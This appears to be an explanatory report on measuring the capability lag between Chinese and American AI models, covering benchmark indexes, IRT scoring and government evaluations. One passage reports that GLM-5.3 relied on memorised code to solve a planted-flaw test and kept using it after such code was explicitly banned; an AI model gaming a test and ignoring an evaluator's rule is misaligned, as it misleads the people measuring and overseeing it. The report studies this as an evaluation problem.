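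METR's older estimate, cited in *METR Time Horizons*, was that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. At that pace, a follower seven months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader can. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2023 had been about 131 days, or 4.3 months, which would make the leader's tasks 3.1 times as long as the follower's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November. With the same seven-month lag, the leader's tasks are now about 3.8 times as long.

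The best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which is more than three working days. A follower seven months behind would manage about 7 hours at the current pace, less than one working day, and 13.5 hours at the old pace. These figures assume that a follower that matches an older American model in overall capability can also handle tasks of the same length. That may not be true, since METR's tasks are largely about software.

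A shrinking lag therefore doesn't always mean that the follower is catching up. If the doubling time for task length and the lag both fell from 7 months to 3.6, the leader's models could still complete tasks twice as long as the follower's, even though the lag in months had nearly halved.

The opposite problem appears when the leader hardly improves. GPT-4 scored 126.19 on the ECI in March 2023, and in April 2024 the best American model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 127.61. A Chinese model with 126 points that April would have been 13 months behind, and one with 128 would have been slightly ahead. That two-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on either American model's score. Epoch AI's 14-month maximum dates from this period, a few weeks before the first Chinese model matched GPT-4.

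Claims that the gap is closing need the same care. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of AiEnsured, told NDTV that 10 months had become four and that soon there would be no gap. That compares the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The midpoints fell from 8 months to 5.5, a drop of nearly a third. If task length doubled every 4.3 months in 2025 and every 3.6 months in 2026, Chinese models went from 1.9 doublings behind to 1.5, or from a factor of about 3.6 in task length to about 2.9. This conversion is rough because the institute and METR use different tests, but it suggests that Chinese models did narrow the gap, and that the gap in capability shrank proportionally less than the lag in months did.

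## Combining test scores into one measure of capability

To work out that a Chinese model matches an American one from five months earlier, an analyst needs a single score for each model. Few models have taken all the same tests, and the tests differ in difficulty, so a simple average of the results isn't a fair comparison. Some analysts use a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Others take a weighted average of chosen tests, or ask people which model's answers they prefer. These methods can give very different gaps for the same models.

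### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where students often sit different versions of an exam. Its simplest version gives each student one ability, $\theta$, and each question one difficulty, $\delta$. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests American and Chinese models, uses this version with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

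$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by $e$, or about 2.7.

Suppose three models attempt three tasks many times each, except that model A never tries task 3 and model C never tries task 1. They succeed at these rates:

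| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 50% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | – | 88% | 50% |

The natural logarithm of the odds gives $\theta - \delta$ for each pair. It is 2 for a success rate of 88%, 1 for 73%, 0 for 50% and −1 for 27%. The formula uses only this difference, so the analyst can choose where to set zero.

1. Set the difficulty of task 1 to 0. Model A then has an ability of 1 and model B has 2.
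2. Model A solves task 2 half the time, so that task's difficulty is 1. Model B's 73% agrees with this.
3. Model B solves task 3 only 27% of the time, so its difficulty is 3.
4. Model C solves task 3 half the time, so its ability is 3. Its 88% on task 2 agrees.

The formula also predicts the missing results. Model C should solve task 1 about 95% of the time, and model A should solve task 3 about 12% of the time.

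Real results never fit this neatly, and a model often tries each task only once, so a computer program searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most probable. With the values above, for example, the chance that model B solves the first two tasks and fails the third is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73, or 47%. The program multiplies such probabilities across all models and adjusts its estimates until the product stops rising.

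In this simple version, two models that try the same tasks and solve the same number get the same ability score, whichever tasks they solved. So IRT ranks models with complete results exactly as an average would. Its advantages are that it works even when some results are missing and that its scale has no ceiling at 100%.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and compared V4 with three American models.

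| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
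| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

In the cybersecurity and software tests, the models work as agents, taking many steps with tools. CAISI gave them all the same agent program and a fixed token budget. The budget was 1 million tokens for CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, with different kinds of token weighted differently. Using the same setup makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the budget could lower the score of a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer.

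CAISI reports abilities on a scale like that of chess ratings, on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 is 460 points behind GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

$$3^{460/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93% of the time if V4 solves it 50% of the time, and 58% of the time if V4 solves it 10% of the time. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds of success should be between 10 and 16 times V4's.

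The percentages in the table show a much smaller gap than that. GPT-5.5's odds are about 5 times V4's on CTF-Archive-Diamond and only 1.5 times on SWE-Bench Verified. Much of the discrepancy arises because the factor of 12.5 applies to a single task, whereas a benchmark mixes tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose V4 solves a third of a benchmark's tasks 98% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 2% of the time. V4 would score 50%, and GPT-5.5, with odds 12.5 times as high on every task, would score only 71%.

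The American model closest to V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also compared the two countries' trends, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and again found an American lead of roughly eight months. This gap is backward-looking, so it doesn't predict when a Chinese model will match GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much shorter lag. In its technical report, V4 is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found V4 weaker mainly on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI considered most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

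CAISI's choice of weights also made V4 look worse. Each domain counts equally, so CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only cybersecurity test, has three times the weight of each mathematics competition. CAISI ran only some of that test's tasks, so V4's score on it is partly an estimate. With these weights, V4's average score is 20 percentage points below GPT-5.5's. The gap would be 14 points if all nine benchmarks counted equally, which would also be a reasonable choice.

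### How far to trust CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls on chips. But it isn't obvious which result would suit the department, since people use both large and small gaps to defend the controls. A related objection is that outsiders can't rerun the private tests. CAISI built PortBench and had not published a full description of it when the evaluation came out.

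CAISI chose its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, to check that it was running the model properly. GPQA-Diamond consists of science questions, so this check can't reveal a fault in the agent tests.

Epoch AI, which is not part of any government, offers better reassurance. In its September data, V4 Pro scores 149.24 on the ECI, just below GPT-5's 150. So two organisations with different tests and different interests matched V4 with the same American model.

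A commenter in the online thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* raised a stronger objection, that the comparison seemed to miss GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Both score higher than V4 on Epoch AI's index, though within the margin of error. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before V4 and scores 151.00. The first American model to pass that score was Gemini 3 Pro, five months before K2.6. By Epoch AI's trend line, K2.6 was about seven and a half months behind. Eight months therefore seems about right for V4, but China's best model at the time was probably somewhat closer to the American frontier. The UK AI Security Institute's July estimate was also shorter, at four to seven months.

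### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. It uses each model's overall score on a benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models improve. The slope is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because scores rise quickly once models reach that level, and shallow when the tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible.

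For example, GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's original scale. On a benchmark where Sonnet scores 50%, GPT-5 should score 70% if the benchmark's slope is 1 and over 98% if it is 5. An analyst who didn't know the slope might think the 98% score showed a much bigger advance than the 70% score.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, or if the scale were stretched and the slopes flattened to match. So they used an easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to fix the scale's zero and unit. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the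 results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, for example. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's METR time horizon. If that still holds, Kimi K3, which was about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5 in September, could handle tasks about half as long.

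The ECI has several weaknesses:

- Some scores come from the developers, who may publish only flattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards.
- Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, in which case the index understates how far behind Chinese models are.
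- If somebody split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count almost double, although the questions would be the same.
- Mathematics and reasoning probably have too much weight compared with the work people want models to do.

Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. But Epoch AI has full rights over the index and has published the code.

### Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries

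On this index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. In Epoch AI's day-by-day series, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The series leaves out the first model from each country because neither was probably at the true frontier in 2023, when the data begin.

That series ends around the start of 2026, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Applying the same 1-point tolerance to Epoch AI's September data gives an average gap of 6.0 months for January to August 2026. The gap peaked at 7.8 months on 30 March and fell to 4.4 months the next day, when Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus. It was 4.4 months again when Kimi K3 came out in July. The 2026 average is slightly below the long-run average, but the difference is small compared with how much the gap changes from one release to the next.

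The American frontier then moved quickly. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, matching Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score is about 6 points above the trend line Epoch AI fitted in September.

A Chinese model would need about 169 points to be as close to Fable 5.2 as K3 was to Fable 5. That is nearly 12 points more than K3 scored, or about ten months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three months after K3 and is unlikely to have gained that much, so the score gap has probably widened.

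### Weighted indexes

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It runs a set of benchmarks and takes a weighted average of the scores:

$$I = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

where $s$ is the score on each test and the weights $w$ add up to 1. Anyone can follow the calculation, but the weights are a matter of judgement and can change the gap a lot. Suppose the leader scores 80 and 60 on two tests, and the follower scores 78 and 40. If the first test has three-quarters of the weight, the follower is 6.5 points behind. With equal weights, it is 11 points behind.

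In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model with 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, including Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up. New American releases also widened the gap, so the 18-point difference reflects both the models and the change in method.

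Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable. Kimi K2.6 had 54 points in the spring, more than the much stronger K3.1 Pro has now. Epoch AI's method handles new tests better because it re-estimates every model's score on the same scale.

The Decoder pointed out that the index showed a fairly steady gap between the two countries in spring 2026, while CAISI's chart showed it widening. Their different scales may explain part of this. If the leader improves from 73% to 95% on a test and the follower from 50% to 72%, the gap stays at 23 percentage points. On an IRT scale, the leader's advantage doubles from about 1 unit to 2, because going from 73% to 95% takes a bigger increase in ability than going from 50% to 72%. CAISI and Artificial Analysis also use different tests, which may contribute to the difference.

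The choice of index matters less for broad patterns. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, measured models with the ECI and repeated the analysis with the Artificial Analysis index. The repeat was possible for 10,192 of the 18,574 papers, and the two main results it rechecked kept the same direction.

### Rankings by human preference

Arena, formerly called LMArena, asks people to compare models directly. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, using the formula behind chess ratings:

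$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the simple IRT formula on a different scale, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty. If A's rating is 40 points higher than B's, people should prefer A's answer about 56% of the time, and if it is 400 points higher, about 91%.

Arena can cover requests with no single right answer, such as writing a speech or designing a web page. But voters often can't tell whether a long proof or program is correct, and they may prefer an answer for its style. Any good model can also handle many everyday requests, which narrows the gaps between models' ratings.

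Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see) when it launched in July. K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking. But in Epoch AI's September data, K3 is 5.2 points below Fable 5, 3.7 below GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly below Opus 4.8. K3 may have been the best model for building attractive web pages, but that doesn't make it the most capable overall.

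### Why a percentage is not a length of time

Some of the most widely repeated claims about the gap are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the leading American model 2.7% ahead in March and said the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports 3%, a later figure from the same Bloomberg series, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The series had stood at 15% earlier in the year.

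Converting any of these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising on the tests behind them. The China Daily article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, but his estimate doesn't come from Bloomberg's 3% figure.

Percentages also shrink as tests saturate, meaning that the best models get close to full marks. Suppose both countries' models gain one unit of ability every six months, and the Chinese model is always exactly six months behind. On a single test with a difficulty of 0, the scores would be:

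| Month | American model | Chinese model | Difference in points | Difference as a share of the American score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 23 | 46% |
| 6 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 32% |
| 12 | 88% | 73% | 15 | 17% |
| 18 | 95% | 88% | 7 | 8% |
| 24 | 98% | 95% | 3 | 3% |

A newspaper could report that the gap had fallen from 46% to a record low of 3%, although the follower's lag in months had not shrunk. At month 24, the follower would still make 2.6 times as many mistakes as the leader.

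Real tests show the same effect. In late 2025, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a saturated test of general knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%, a relative gap of less than 1%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that was far from saturated, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%, so Kimi's score was 46% lower than GPT-5's.

Saturation may have affected Bloomberg's series too. On Epoch AI's scale, which has no ceiling, the best Chinese model was 8.6 points behind at the start of 2026 and 8.9 at the end of June, while Bloomberg's figure fell from 15% to 6% over roughly the same period. Kimi K3 then cut Epoch AI's gap to about 5 points in July, so some of the later narrowing was real. ChinaTechNews's report on the series mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, but doesn't explain how Bloomberg calculated the percentages.

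Stanford's figure may also depend on where the scale puts zero. In earlier editions, Stanford calculated the overall gap from Arena ratings, whose zero point is arbitrary. Near a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no vote would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The ECI has the same problem, since K3's deficit to Fable 5 is 3.2% on the published scale but 6.8% when converted to the original paper's scale.

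The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compared the 2.7% gap with one of "17.5-31.6 percentage points" in May 2023. The two figures use different units, so the comparison makes the change look more precisely measured than it is. Stanford's report also found that models from the two countries had "traded the lead" several times since early 2025. By contrast, the State of AI Report found that no Chinese model had ranked first on Arena by mid-2026, though some had reached the top five, and the lead never changed hands on Epoch AI's index. Stanford may have counted near-ties or narrower rankings as changes of lead.

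### Is capability one quantity?

All these scores are based on the assumption that it makes sense to rank models in a single order from less to more capable. Ho and colleagues tested this by checking how well one capability number predicts a model's results. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. Beyond the benchmarks, it accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. One number would be unlikely to predict this much if capability consisted of unrelated skills.

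The errors followed a pattern, however. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that two numbers explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was general capability, and the second, jokingly called "Claudiness", was high for models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

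*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, makes the more basic objection that even if the order is right, the distances between scores depend on the assumptions of the statistical model, much as with IQ. A rise from 150 to 160 on the ECI may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. This is a serious problem for claims that the gap in points has doubled or halved. It matters less for a lag in months, because finding the old American model that matches a new Chinese one requires only the right order, unless the analyst has to interpolate between two models.

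But the ranking can also depend on what the tests measure. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall. Yet V4 is 1 to 5 percentage points ahead in all three mathematics competitions and 14 to 17 behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A difference in general ability alone would not produce this pattern, except by chance. If CAISI had tested only science and mathematics, V4 would have averaged 89% and Opus 88%. That would have put V4 level with a model less than three months old, much as DeepSeek reported.

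## How the choice of tests changes the answer

Open-weight models look nearly twice as far behind closed models on private benchmarks as on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) compared the two groups on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The results for Chinese open-weight models alone are almost the same from July 2024 onwards.

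### Timing each threshold

Ihle and colleagues divided each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to reach several thresholds, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was the first open-weight model to reach some of the same ones, on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. The study has about 110 such data points.

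Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the team dropped a data point if some untested model would probably have reached the threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements. The team overruled it in several cases, always to keep a data point it had rejected.

This method gives longer lags than comparing a new model with its nearest American equivalent, because a new model often passes several thresholds at once and American models passed the lowest of them longest ago. On Epoch AI's index, for instance, American models had passed the previous Chinese record 7.1 months before Kimi K3's launch, and K3's own score 4.4 months before it. A launch-day comparison gives only the 4.4-month lag, while threshold timing also counts the longer ones. The 8 to 10 months therefore can't be compared directly with most other estimates of the gap. The results for public and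 private tests can still be compared with each other, because Ihle and colleagues used the same method for both.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

Ihle and colleagues suspect that makers of open-weight models leave some test questions in their training data, train towards the tests, or both. Training towards a test doesn't require a copy of the answers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and use them for reinforcement learning.

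Models can also remember the material used to build a private test. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, planted flaws in open-source code and asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some runs the remembered code gave an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly banned remembered code, but the model repeatedly used it. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so memorisation would explain the longer lag on private tests only if open-weight models benefit from it more.

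At least one private test goes against the pattern. AA-Briefcase tests models on long office projects, and Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps all of its tasks secret. Kimi K3 came second with a rating of 1543, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1574. If these ratings work like Arena's, graders would prefer Fable's work about 54% of the time.

Another possible cause is poor hosting. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run its open-weight model through another company, and some of these companies serve the model badly. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosted copies of GLM-5.2 with a reference copy that it ran itself from the official weights. On a set of difficult science questions, the worst hosted copies scored no more than half as high as the reference copy, because the hosts cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. Most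 hosted copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, did about as well as the reference. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that hosts had more trouble with new models than with established ones, and people most want results just after a launch. Careful testers can catch many of these faults. Epoch AI, for example, normally resolves all errors before it publishes a score.

Closed developers may also have had better access to some of the private tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has seen most of them. The organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have to send their questions through closed developers' own services, where they could leak. If this helped American models reach the thresholds earlier, the lag measured on private tests is too long. Open-weight models' scores on public tests may also be too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert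 knowledge, every score used to mark when these models reached a threshold came from public or self-reported sources.

The public and private tests also cover different skills. All three benchmarks in the study's "reasoning" category are private, and that category has the longest lag. Ihle and colleagues think secrecy is the more important factor, but Chinese models may just be weaker at reasoning. Training towards known tests probably explains part of the difference between public and private lags, but we can't tell how much from this study. Recalculating the private lag from SimpleBench, WeirdML and METR's time horizons alone would remove most of the concern about access, since a single independent tester ran each of them in a consistent way, but it wouldn't remove the concern about hosting.

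### Kimi K3's first week

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results from 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count. It tied Fable 5 on one more, and five of its 12 wins over Fable 5 were by less than a point. Moonshot acknowledged in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The benchmarks suited a model that is good at vision and tool use. Of the 35, 12 tested vision, 12 tested agentic tasks, 8 tested coding, and 3 tested knowledge and reasoning. As scaling01 noted, none tested cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics.

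Within hours of the launch, K3 also became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's front-end coding ranking. It scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By Arena's formula, users would prefer K3's web pages to Fable's about 57% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third overall on 17 July, and first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine work in business software.

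Axios then announced that China had "erased" America's lead, citing two Arena rankings. Google's shares fell 4.4% that day and Nvidia's fell more than 2%. NDTV reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that K3 showed the US shouldn't slow AI development with too much regulation. Mowshowitz called the headline wrong and said people repeatedly declare the American lead gone after one impressive benchmark result for a Chinese model. He guessed that K3 was about six months behind, and at least four.

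Weaker results soon followed on FrontierMath, where K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. On Tier 4, the hardest section, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

On 23 July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in developing attacks from 41 known software flaws. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, which the leading American models reached on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the best American models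 completed 28.5. K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards. That was a sensible way to compare the models' capabilities, but ordinary customers can't get the same help from the American models. K3's safeguards, however, didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

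By then opinion had shifted, with Semafor calling K3 "meh" and neither better nor cheaper than the leading American models. The price claim was overstated, because Artificial Analysis had measured an average cost of $0.94 a task for K3, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04) and about half as much as Opus 4.8 ($1.80).

### How the lag varies by domain

A single model can have several lags, depending on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June on Artificial Analysis's general index. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it 4 months behind on short cybersecurity tasks, where it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly 7 months older than GLM-5.2. The institute gives less weight to the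 network result because it has fewer such tests. A model may also stop partway through the network because it can't keep a long plan going, even if it has the necessary cyber skills.

These two figures are the ends of UK AISI's published range of four to seven months. For most of 2025, the range was six to ten months. The institute says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

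Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's own cyber index in October. The two organisations' tests seem to rank the models differently, so this doesn't show that the gap had grown since UK AISI's measurement. If Epoch AI counts from GLM-5.3's launch in August, it matched that model with American models from January or February, but UK AISI had already matched the older GLM-5.2 with models from February on its short tasks.

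Even within cybersecurity, the choice of test can determine whether China appears to have caught up. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese models were closing in on American ones at finding and exploiting flaws. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). The same article put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%.

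In September, Epoch AI published a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about 7 months behind.

| Area tested | Chinese or open-weight model | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding (Arena) | Kimi K3 | First |
| Routine work in business software (AutomationBench-AA) | Kimi K3 | First |
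| General index (Artificial Analysis) | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| General index (Artificial Analysis) | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months behind |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months behind |
| Simulated company network (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months behind |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight models | About 7 months behind |
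| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | Kimi K3 | More than 7 months behind |

Scaling01 calculated a much shorter lag for K3 on the Artificial Analysis index than its lag of four to five months on Epoch AI's index. One reason may be that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is good at both.

Chinese models are strongest mostly in practical areas where developers can train them on many similar tasks. They are further behind in research-level mathematics and long cyberattacks. But K3 came close to first on AA-Briefcase, which involves long projects, and Chinese models are nearly level with US models on short competition problems in mathematics.

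### Tokens, tools and effort

A model that may use more tokens can reason for longer, try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports what happened when testers gave GPT-5.3 Codex another try at the hacking tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens. The length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The same source says this length has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the increase is equivalent to

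$$5.7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

of progress. Some of the improvement probably came from having a second chance. Even so, comparing a Chinese model on a small budget with an American one on a large budget could produce most of a year's lag by itself.

Giving both American and Chinese models more tokens may change the lag very little. UK AISI gave each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and more tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same American models.

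The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts with different models. UK AISI estimated that 100 million tokens in its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A user could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Many of those attempts might fail at the same step, but comparing models at equal cost would still treat cheap Chinese models more favourably than comparing them at equal token counts.

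Giving models tools can also change the gap between them. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard questions about images, K3 and Fable 5 both scored 23% in Moonshot's tests. When the models could write and run Python code, Fable 5 scored 46% and K3 scored 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools instead cut Fable 5's lead from about 10 points to 7.

An agent also needs a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that gives it tools and passes messages back and forth. Epoch AI reports that changing this program altered GPT-5's score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. On another coding test, DeepSWE, K3 scored about the same with Moonshot's own program (67.5%) as with a simple standard one (67.3%). But Moonshot warns that K3 can become highly unstable if the program doesn't return the model's earlier reasoning to it. Using the same program for every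 model would therefore still underestimate K3 if that program didn't suit it.

Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, the only setting available at launch, and used the top setting for most of the rival models too. Its table is therefore a reasonable comparison of what each model can do at its best. It is a weaker guide to everyday use, because people often choose a lower setting to save time or money. Mowshowitz thought K3 typically used far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would on similar tests. K3 took nearly an hour on the average AA-Briefcase task.

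Safeguards also complicate the comparison, because requests that Fable 5 refuses can pass automatically to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Some of the "Fable 5" scores in Moonshot's table may therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8. Those scores fairly test the product people can buy, but not Fable 5 itself.

### Has the gap closed, held steady or widened?

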